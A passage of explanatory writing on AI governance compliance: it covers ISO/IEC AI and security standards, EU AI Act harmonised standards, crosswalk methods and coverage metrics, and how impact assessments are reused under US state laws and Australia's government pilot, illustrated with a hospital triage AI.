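Most of the new work is in clause 6. For the security standard, the company looks for ways information could leak, become wrong or become unavailable. The triage software could underrate older patients even if every record stays confidential, correct and available. A security manager who just adds "AI" as one more line in the existing risk list would probably miss that risk.

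Both standards have an annex of controls, 93 for security and 38 for AI. The company decides which ones it needs and justifies leaving out the rest in a document called a statement of applicability. Some controls, such as those on suppliers and event logs, appear in both annexes in similar form. Others, such as recording where training data came from, have no close match in the security annex.

Most device makers use ISO 13485, a quality standard that keeps an older clause layout, so the triage supplier has to match the requirements by content instead of by clause number.

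### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society but lets it choose the method. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to do the assessment. It is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI (IEC, 2025), so both the supplier and the hospital could follow it. It contains only guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

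The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) shows that an assessment should cover the people directly affected and others with an interest, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures in response. The document also includes an example template. ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release.

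Including benefits is useful because Article 27 of the AI Act does not require them in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The triage software might shorten the wait for most patients and lengthen it for a few with dangerous conditions. A manager who sees both effects in one document can judge whether a second nurse would keep the benefit and remove most of the harm. The manager could also use the benefit to excuse the harm, so the assessment should identify who benefits and who is harmed.

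According to BSI (2025), the British standards body, one annex covers aligning the assessment with others, including privacy, human rights, financial and environmental assessments. The hospital could therefore reuse facts from its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and refer to its conclusions. But the annex is only informative, so the hospital would still need the Commission's questionnaire for its FRIA, with the ISO/IEC 42005 assessment as a supporting working paper.

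### When a standard gives legal credit

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system must show that it does not comply. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard.

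By late October 2026, one AI Act standard had reached that stage. EN 18286 covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft, prEN 18286, in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of the final standard to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The text was the same between those dates, but providers that followed it got no legal credit until the citation.

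The quality management standard EN 18286 stands alone for now, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the rest. A quality management standard can make the triage supplier set up a procedure for testing its software, but the supplier still has to work out for itself what test results are good enough.

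Even the presumption that a supplier following EN 18286 meets the Act's quality management duty is open to argument. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3. The European Commission's request for the standards described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus then rewrote Article 40(2), which now mentions a presumption for both sections, but in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 40(1) still names only Section 2. The Commission is unlikely to have cited EN 18286 if it thought the citation had no effect, and following the standard is good evidence of compliance in any case. But a supplier in a dispute should be ready to prove that it meets Article 17 without relying on the presumption.

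For some companies, the need for an outside assessor also depends on whether they have applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may check its own conformity if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If it has applied only part of them, or none exist, it normally needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the standards bodies do not deliver standards, or their standards deal poorly with fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that give the same presumption of conformity.

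The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. Such a standard for medical devices could save the triage supplier much of the comparison described below, but the Act sets no date for one.

Because these standards carry legal weight, it matters who writes them. The committee in charge includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, calls on the Commission to make the process more open. The concern resembles Edelman's about civil rights law, since experts from the regulated companies help write the standards by which authorities will judge those companies.

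### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lacks

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the EU has not cited that standard in its Official Journal. The Commission says it asked for a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the AI Act.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on what the organisation wants to achieve, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The triage supplier could therefore list the loss of its largest hospital customer as its main risk under ISO's definition, but that loss is not a risk under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this difference by requiring an assessment of effects on people, though the company still decides how much weight to give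 them.

The company also decides what its certificate covers. A certificate for "AI development at the Lyon office" would be accurate but useless to the hospital if another office built the triage software. By contrast, the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) ties quality to compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers.

The work behind an ISO certificate is still a good start. The draft European standard, EN 18286, did not require a separate quality system, and it recommended that device makers build its requirements into their ISO 13485 processes. It also included annexes matching its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The triage supplier would therefore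 do best to extend its device system to meet EN 18286, and get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only if customers ask for one. ISO/IEC 42001 would suit the hospital better, because the hospital is a deployer and EN 18286 was not written for deployers.

Security certificates have a similar limit. Article 42 presumes that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in two cases. In the first, the system has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that document covers. In the second, the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate fits neither case, so the supplier can use its security evidence, but the certificate does not create a presumption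 of compliance.

### Building a crosswalk

A company that wants to reuse its controls first needs to know which new requirements they meet. It can find out with a crosswalk, a table that relates the requirements of one framework to those of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a method for making these tables for security and privacy, and the method also works for AI.

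*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains why NIST needed a method for writing crosswalks, the tables that link requirements in one document to those in another. Many crosswalks show only that two requirements are related. A table might link a rule on "identity governance" to another on "account management" without showing whether they are equivalent, they overlap, or one is a precondition for the other. Readers then have to study both documents, so the table saves them little time. NIST asks anyone writing a crosswalk to record its purpose, choose a style of relationship, and then evaluate the pairs and document how they relate.

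For the triage supplier, the purpose could be to find out which AI Act requirements its security and device controls already meet. The next step is to split each framework into single requirements. For example, "Test the software against limits fixed in advance and keep the results" contains three requirements: fix the limits, test the software, and keep the results. If the company treats these as one requirement and keeps records of tests that had no limits, a rating of "partly met" will not show which part is missing.

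The company then compares each AI requirement with what it already has to do. cybersader's *OLIR*, a page from a small software project, lists the five relationships that NIST's public catalogue accepts. In the examples below, "existing" means the company's security and device rules.

| Relationship | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: both ask for the same thing | Both require version control for technical documents | Reuses the control |
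| Superset: the existing rule asks for more | The company must keep all logs for two years, and the AI Act requires at least six months | Reuses the control |
| Subset: the existing rule asks for less | The device file tests accuracy for all patients together, and the AI requirement also covers each age group | Adds the missing part |
| Partial overlap: each asks for something the other does not | The security team checks every supplier's security, and the AI team must check data suppliers' security and the quality of their labels | Adds the missing part |
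| None | No existing rule covers whether a nurse can recognise a wrong urgency level | Builds a new control |

If an employee reads the row on age groups backwards and records a superset, the crosswalk will count the software as tested for older patients when nobody has examined that group separately.

Overlaps cannot be chained either, although exact equivalences can. If requirement A overlaps with B, and B with C, A and C may have nothing in common. A company that joins two published crosswalks to get a third can therefore easily list matches that do not exist.

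A company with many frameworks can avoid most pairwise comparisons between them by writing its own list of controls and mapping each framework to that list. Comparing every pair of *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so six frameworks would need 15, compared with six if each is mapped to a central list.

Each control then gets evidence, an owner and a test. For example, the head of engineering might review every quarter who can change the model and its training data, and remove anyone who no longer needs access. This control serves the security standard, the device quality system and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The evidence is a dated list of the people with access and those removed. A written policy would not be enough, because it shows only what the company intended. To test the control, someone from another team picks three people who left the company that year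 and checks when they lost access.

If one framework requires a yearly review and another a quarterly one, a shared control must run quarterly. This can make a common set of controls more demanding than any single law. The Responsible AI Institute, a membership organisation that offers its own assessment, noticed this when it compared its yes-or-no criteria with guidance for US federal agencies. Patil and Drukarch report in *From Compliance Checkbox to Best Practice* that the guidance did not explicitly require several of the criteria, including diverse teams and contingency planning. They take this as a reason to use the full list. It is also a reason to record the source of each control, so that a small company short of time can tell which controls are legally required and which are only good practice.

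Finally, someone has to keep the table current. According to the same cybersader page, nothing in NIST's catalogue automatically flags a crosswalk as out of date when a framework changes. An AI Act crosswalk from June 2026, for example, would lack every change the Omnibus made in July. The company should check its table whenever a framework has a new version, and whenever the company changes the software or the control.

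### Official crosswalks

Several public bodies save companies some of this work by publishing crosswalks, which are tables that relate one framework to another. NIST has issued crosswalks for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. In October 2023, it and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority made one that relates the framework to AI Verify, which combines a list of process checks with software for testing AI models. Singapore later also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. A Singaporean company that has worked through AI Verify can use these tables to see which parts of the other two frameworks it has probably covered at least in part.

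A table that maps one framework to another, called a crosswalk, is less likely to misrepresent either one if the owners of both have agreed on it. It cannot show whether a company carries out the controls, and it gives no legal credit. NIST also runs a public programme in which experts submit crosswalks in a standard format, so that others can compare them in one place.

The crosswalk with the most legal weight is an annex in the harmonised standard itself. Every harmonised AI standard cited in the Official Journal will have one, mapping the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The Commission reviews the standard before citing it, and the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. The supplier should therefore read the annex before buying any other crosswalk.

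### Coverage of 85% with 60% met

In a hypothetical example, a supplier splits the AI Act's requirements for its software into 40 separate items and compares them with its existing controls.

| Relationship | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | Fully met |
| Superset | 15 | Fully met |
| Subset | 6 | Partly met |
| Partial overlap | 4 | Partly met |
| None | 6 | Not met |
| **Total** | **40** | |

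If a crosswalk counts every requirement that has a related control, coverage is 34 out of 40, or 85%. The controls fully meet only 24 requirements, or 60%. Both figures are correct, but a board that sees only the 85% will think the company is nearly finished. Some compliance teams count a partial match as half a point, which gives 72.5% here, but that figure doesn't show which requirements are incomplete and has no legal meaning.

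The hours of work remaining are a better guide. Suppose each partly met requirement needs another six hours and each missing one needs 20. The company then has 60 hours of work on the partly met requirements and 120 on the missing ones, so the six missing requirements, 15% of the list, take two thirds of the time.

The AI requirements with no match in existing standards will usually be those that matter most to patients. Security and quality standards cover documents, access rights and fault reports well, so AI requirements that resemble these are easy to match. But a security standard has no equivalent for checking whether a tired nurse notices a wrong urgency level, or whether the software treats people who need an interpreter fairly. A company that starts its crosswalk with the easiest matches will reach these questions last.

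A November 2026 comparison checked Adrian Saxton's AI Adoption Controls Framework, one person's own set of controls, against 31 items from the AI Act. The controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and one item is deliberately out of scope. Coverage is therefore 55% counting only direct matches, or 97% counting partial ones as well. Saxton publishes the numbers separately, gives each row a confidence rating, and discloses that AI helped to draft the table before he reviewed it. These are good practices, although no outside reviewer is named.

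The 60% figure is also correct only if every control works. If the company checks the evidence behind the 24 and finds that four controls have not run since spring, it can prove only 20, or 50%.

### Why one auditor may not accept another's work

Even a perfect match between two requirements does not oblige an auditor to accept what another has done.

The audits may cover different parts of the company. The triage supplier's security certificate might cover the servers that run the software but not the laptops a small research team uses to train the model. The notified body would then need new evidence about the training data. Before relying on a certificate, an auditor or a customer should read its scope and the statement of applicability.

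Two auditors can also use the same file to answer different questions. Suppose the software logs each time a nurse overrules it. A security auditor wants to know who can edit the log, while an AI auditor wants to know how often nurses overrule the software and whether they were right. The AI auditor still has to check this even if the security auditor finds nothing wrong with the log.

Evidence goes out of date at different rates. A list of people with access to the model is out of date as soon as someone joins or leaves. An accuracy test can remain valid for a year if nothing changes, but it can become invalid as soon as the company retrains the model. The company should therefore label access evidence with a date, and accuracy evidence with the model's version number and the patients it covers.

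Auditors are also responsible for their own conclusions, which limits how far they can rely on others' work. Under the international standards for financial audits, external auditors must judge whether a company's internal audit department is objective, competent and systematic before they use its work. They must then repeat some of that work, and they remain fully responsible for their opinion. A notified body that certifies the triage software has a similar reason to be careful, because it could lose its designation if the software turns out to be unsafe.

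To make reliance easier, the company could ask the security auditor and the notified body, before either starts, what form the access evidence should take, what period it should cover and how large a sample they need. Its engineers can then prepare a single export if both will accept it, and the company will know before June if they won't.

### Internal audit

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require regular internal audits by people who do not audit their own work, and the company can run these as one programme. An internal auditor who visits the engineering team can test the access control once and record the result against the security standard, the device system and the AI requirements.

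Internal auditors' main advantage is that they can look anywhere in the company. Outside auditors usually see only the sites and systems their contract covers, and AstraZeneca's ethics auditors had to let business units suggest which projects to examine. An internal audit department that reports to the board can compile its own list of AI systems from purchase records and software licences, then ask why some are missing from the official inventory.

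Internal audit must stay out of the work it checks. If the internal auditor designs the crosswalk, chooses the controls and writes the evidence template, nobody independent is left to notice a requirement marked as met by mistake. Compliance staff should own the crosswalk, and the internal auditor should sample the rows marked "fully met" and try to prove them wrong. In the invented example, a reasonable start would be to test six of the 24, chosen partly at random and partly by how much harm a mistake could do.

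Many internal auditors come from finance or IT and will need help with AI. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm. They had to piece together their questions from many frameworks and found it hard to decide which were relevant. The thesis also compares AI auditing frameworks with four common IT audit frameworks and finds that the AI frameworks had to cover more topics. Software dashboards could cover the technical parts but fell short on human oversight and effects on society. The interviews took place at a single firm before the AI Act was final, so the auditors' difficulties may have eased since. Dashboards probably still fall short for the triage software, because finding out why nurses accept its suggestions means spending a night shift with them. An auditor who knows IT could do that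 together with a nurse from another hospital.

### Counting the savings

Certification bodies can spend less time on an audit that covers several standards. The International Accreditation Forum, whose rules these bodies have followed worldwide, capped the reduction at 20% of the auditors' time. The reduction depends on how far the organisation has merged its systems and how many of the standards each auditor is qualified to assess.

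Suppose the supplier would need six auditor days for security and four for AI in separate audits. A combined audit could save at most two of those ten days, or €3,000 if an auditor day costs €1,500. The cap is a planning rule that limits the discount on the auditors' invoice, and it does not measure what companies gain overall.

The staff time saved could be worth more. If each of the 24 fully met requirements needs three hours of evidence work, and engineers would have had to repeat that work for a separate AI audit, using one set of evidence saves 72 hours, or €2,880 at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. Building the crosswalk takes 80 hours, at two hours for each of the 40 requirements, so the company loses eight hours in the first year. In later years, if updating the table takes 20 hours, the company saves 52 hours a year.

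These figures are invented, but a company can replace them with its own by recording the hours its staff spend on each audit and on the crosswalk, for one year before it combines the audits and one year after. It should also count the faults each audit finds. If both the hours and the faults found fall by a third, the company has either fixed its problems or started to look less closely. An internal auditor can find out which by testing a few controls that the combined audit skipped.

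## When an assessment made for one law counts for another

An assessment made under one law can meet a duty under another only if the second law allows it, whereas auditors can agree among themselves to accept the same evidence. Article 27 of the AI Act lets a hospital draw on its DPIA or, in similar cases, on an earlier FRIA. Several American states and the Australian government have their own rules, which differ in how much credit they give earlier work and in who decides whether it was good enough.

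### Acceptance, presumption and defence

Suppose an AI law requires employers to assess their recruitment software and take reasonable care that it does not discriminate. One employer has already assessed its software under a privacy law and follows a recognised risk framework. The AI law could give the employer credit by accepting the earlier assessment, presuming compliance or providing a defence.

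| | What the employer gains | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | It does not have to write another assessment | The employer shows, if asked, that the privacy assessment is good enough |
| Presumption | A court starts by assuming that it took reasonable care | The state has to prove that it did not |
| Defence | It avoids liability for a violation | The state proves the violation, then the employer proves that it meets the conditions of the defence |

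Acceptance matters least to a rejected applicant, because it settles only whether the employer has done its paperwork. A presumption can decide the case if the company holds the evidence of discrimination and the state cannot get it. A defence can leave a proven violation unpunished. Legislators offer defences hoping that companies will look for faults if they don't have to fear the consequences of finding them.

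### Comparable assessments under state privacy laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so states have written their own. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws in effect in February 2026. Seventeen of them required some kind of assessment, and so did a narrower law in Florida. Most of these laws exempt public bodies and health records that federal law already protects, so they would rarely apply to a public hospital. They matter more to retailers, app makers and advertisers.

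myctrl.tools' *59.1-580.F* reproduces the clause in Virginia's law. It accepts an assessment made for another law if the assessment has a "reasonably comparable scope and effect." myctrl.tools' *47-18-3206(e)* has almost the same words for Tennessee. Both laws are in force. The saving can be large. If an assessment takes 40 hours, a company that wrote a separate one for each of the 18 states would spend 720 hours. If it wrote one and spent two hours checking it against each of the other 17 laws, it would spend 74.

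The clause does not define "scope" or "effect". A sensible reading is that both assessments should cover the same data, use and people, and make the company consider the same harms. Suppose a European company sells a fitness app in Virginia and already has a DPIA for it. Virginia law requires companies to weigh the benefits of the processing to themselves, their customers and the public against the risks to customers. A DPIA examines whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which is a similar but not identical test, so the company would be wise to add a page on benefits.

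The company decides, without advance approval, that its assessment is comparable, and the state attorney general can ask for the document and disagree. This takes little effort for everyone, but the company may not find out that its assessment falls short until there is an investigation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argued that states should write or interpret their rules so that one assessment can serve most or all of them.

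California's test is more exact. Its privacy rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules took effect. A company may use an assessment it wrote for another purpose if the document contains everything California requires, or if the company adds what is missing. This takes more work than judging whether two documents are broadly comparable, but the company knows what it still has to write. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* on 20 November that California's separate rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027.

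### Colorado's short-lived AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in 2024, and it combined all three forms of credit. Companies that used high-risk AI to make important decisions about people had to assess it for discrimination. An assessment made for another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. According to Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*, a company was presumed to have taken reasonable care if it managed its risks in line with the NIST framework, or another that the attorney general might name. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) describes the defence in the bill's original form, which required a company to follow a recognised risk framework and take steps to discover and correct violations.

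No court ever applied any of this. The AI company xAI sued, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, before the 2024 act had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order had criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and cited Colorado's law, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

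The new law does not require impact assessments, so there is no requirement for an earlier assessment to meet. Instead, companies must tell people when they use automated technology in decisions on such things as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what role the technology played. The person can then ask for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

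Work done for other laws can now count toward these notices. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a bank that sends a refused borrower the letter required by federal credit law need not send a "separate or duplicative notice", but only if the letter also meets Colorado's requirements. The bank may add a short statement to the letter to meet them. Schools can use the notice and appeal procedures they already have under federal student records law. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists further accommodations for health care organisations, insurers and makers of medical devices.

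Replacing an assessment with a notice has a drawback. The notice reaches the person concerned, unlike an assessment kept on file, but each refused borrower sees only their own refusal. If a bank's model refuses creditworthy recent immigrants far more often than other creditworthy applicants, none of them can tell from their letters, and this law no longer requires the bank to look for the pattern.

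The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date in late November. At a hearing on the draft rules on 26 October, campaigners including EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules, and business groups asked for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least 12 months after the final rules and for a better fit with companies' existing compliance work.

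### Texas: a defence for finding your own faults

Texas's AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and only the attorney general can bring a case under it. Its text, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), mentions NIST's risk framework for generative AI, and a hurried reader could conclude that following the framework protects a company. It does so only in combination with something else. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation in one of these ways:

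- feedback from a developer, a user of the system or someone else who believes there is a violation
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the NIST framework or another recognised one

So even a company that follows NIST perfectly has no defence under this clause if it learns of the violation from the attorney general, while one that catches the fault in a test has a defence whether or not it follows NIST. This is reasonable, because it rewards companies for finding problems rather than for having a policy. But the clause sets no deadline for finding a violation and doesn't require the company to fix it. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

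The law also contains a rebuttable presumption that everyone used reasonable care. Unlike the presumption behind the EU's harmonised standards, it does not require anyone to follow a standard or framework, or to complete an assessment. Its effect is unclear, since none of the law's prohibitions mentions reasonable care.

Few companies are likely to need either. The law bans only intentional discrimination, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If a Texas supplier's triage software underrated older patients by accident, the supplier would not have broken this law. Penalties are $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot correct.

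A federally insured bank counts as complying with Texas's discrimination ban if it complies with all federal and state banking laws, which is stronger than a presumption of compliance. This is convenient for banks, but if federal regulators relax a banking rule against discrimination, Texas's protection weakens too, without any vote in Texas.

An assessment made for another purpose can still help a Texas company. After a complaint, the attorney general may ask for the system's purpose, the kind of data used to train it, its performance measures, its known limitations and the safeguards around its use. A company with a good DPIA or ISO/IEC 42005 assessment could quickly answer most of these questions.

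### Australia's pilot

Governments face the same problem with their own AI. Between September and November 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, piloted a draft AI impact assessment with volunteers. According to the agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 21 public bodies took part and reported 43 assessments.

The form had 11 sections. Teams whose projects had only low risks could stop after three, and 22 assessments ended there. Another 14 went further, but none completed all the sections and none completed the legal review. The type of the remaining seven assessments is unknown.

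Sixteen of the public bodies returned 23 surveys. In 65% of them, staff said the assessment had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. In 41%, or about nine, they said it had led to a change in the project. Evidence that an assessment changes anything is rare, and this is encouraging even though staff reported no change in half the surveys. But the evidence is weak, because the answers came from the people who had filled in the form, the published results do not show what changed, and most of the projects were low-risk experiments that would have been easy to alter.

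The form itself was not very burdensome. It took five working days or less in nearly 90% of the surveys, but one assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials, including privacy, legal, fraud and security specialists.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that some public bodies found the draft fitted easily into what they already did. Others, such as large operational bodies with their own risk and assurance teams, found that parts of it repeated existing processes, but even they said it had turned up new risks. A form can therefore be largely repetitive and still include a few new questions worth asking.

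The pilot form asked whether a project had already had a privacy assessment and whether the system already had security authorisation (Digital Transformation Agency, *Privacy protection and security*). Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, went further in its own version. Emails that the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released show that Services Australia staff wanted teams to attach any existing privacy assessment and say whether they had carried out all its recommendations, which is more useful than asking only whether an assessment exists. The staff also wanted to drop the lawyers' sign-off that the project met "all legal requirements", because that depends largely on what the project team does after getting the lawyers' advice.

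### How the Australian tool changed

The Digital Transformation Agency published a revised version on 1 December 2025. It changed the name from "assurance framework" to "AI impact assessment tool" because staff had confused it with a national framework with a similar name. Teams now rate each risk both before and after counting any new safeguards. In the pilot, they gave a single rating that already allowed for safeguards, which made it hard to see how much the rating depended on a safeguard that might fail.

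Privacy and security reviews remain separate from the AI assessment, which relies on the privacy work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Privacy protection and security* says it may make sense to do the privacy assessment first, and a team without one has to explain how it considered privacy. Canada's questionnaire similarly gives points for a completed privacy impact assessment.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* lets public bodies keep their existing process if it includes all the provisions of the official tool and delivers "the same (or a higher) risk outcome". If the official tool rates a project as high-risk, the internal process may not rate it as medium. This test is stricter than "reasonably comparable" because it compares results, and anyone can check it by running five projects through both processes.

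However, each public body applies the test to itself. It must tell the Digital Transformation Agency about the high-risk projects it deploys, but a body that rated risks too low would report fewer of them. Having outsiders check a sample of the assessments would close that gap.

Public bodies must meet the assessment requirement by 15 December 2026 and check their existing projects by 30 April 2027. Some asked to exempt projects already under way, but the Digital Transformation Agency refused, saying a two-tier system would undermine public trust. The EU, by contrast, exempted older systems.

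Australian public bodies often duplicate each other's risk and security assessments because they cannot see them, according to the plan for AI in the public service published by the Digital Transformation Agency. The plan includes a central register of generative AI assessments, due by July 2026. Western Australia takes a simpler approach. Under the Office of Digital Government's *WA Government AI Assurance Framework*, teams should fill in the form from existing project documents where possible.

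In late 2024 the British government consulted on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment for companies that draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework. A company could use it to check itself against what the three have in common, but would get no legal credit under any of them.

### Where reuse goes wrong

A privacy assessment can describe a system thoroughly and still miss the harm an AI law addresses. Suppose the employer's privacy assessment explains who sees the applications, how the company protects them and when it deletes them, but does not mention that the software selects women less often than men. A lawyer could argue that the assessment is "comparable" because it covers the same software and applicants.

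California's method is the best way to reuse a privacy assessment for an AI law. The employer lists everything the AI law requires, marks what the privacy assessment already contains and writes the rest. Someone who knows about discrimination should check the list, since a privacy officer may not notice what is missing. Regulators could help by publishing examples of assessments they would accept and ones they would reject.

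A company may also write its assessment for the most lenient state, use it in a slightly stricter one, and then treat the lack of objection there as a reason to use it in a third. If each step loses a tenth of what the next law requires, about 73% is left after three steps. Companies can prevent this by writing for the strictest law first, and regulators can by comparing the assessment with their own law, even if another state has accepted it.

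Companies can shop around among frameworks too. Texas accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, so a company can pick the least demanding one or apply one to a different part of the business. Legislators could name the acceptable frameworks, or let the attorney general do it, as the 2024 Colorado bill did. They could also require the company to have applied the framework to the system in question.

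An assessment can also become outdated when the system it describes changes. Suppose the triage supplier retrains its software, and the share of urgent patients over 75 whose urgency it underrates rises from 9% to 12%. In a hospital that sees 1,000 urgent patients over 75 a year, the software would then underrate 120 of them, not the 90 recorded in the hospital's assessment.

The hospital can respond only if it knows about the change. Colorado's new law requires developers to tell their customers about updates that are likely to affect a system's results. California gives companies 45 days to revise a risk assessment after a material change, and requires a review at least every three years. Australian public bodies must check and update an assessment after a material change, and the policy advises them to watch for changes a supplier makes. Nobody tested that last part in the pilot because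 none of the projects changed enough to need it.

All these rules depend on someone deciding that a change is "material". The hospital could settle this in its contract by requiring a new review whenever the error rate for any age group rises by one percentage point. It should measure the rise from the version it assessed. If it compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that each add 0.8 points will not trigger a review, and the software will underrate 130 older patients a year instead of 90.
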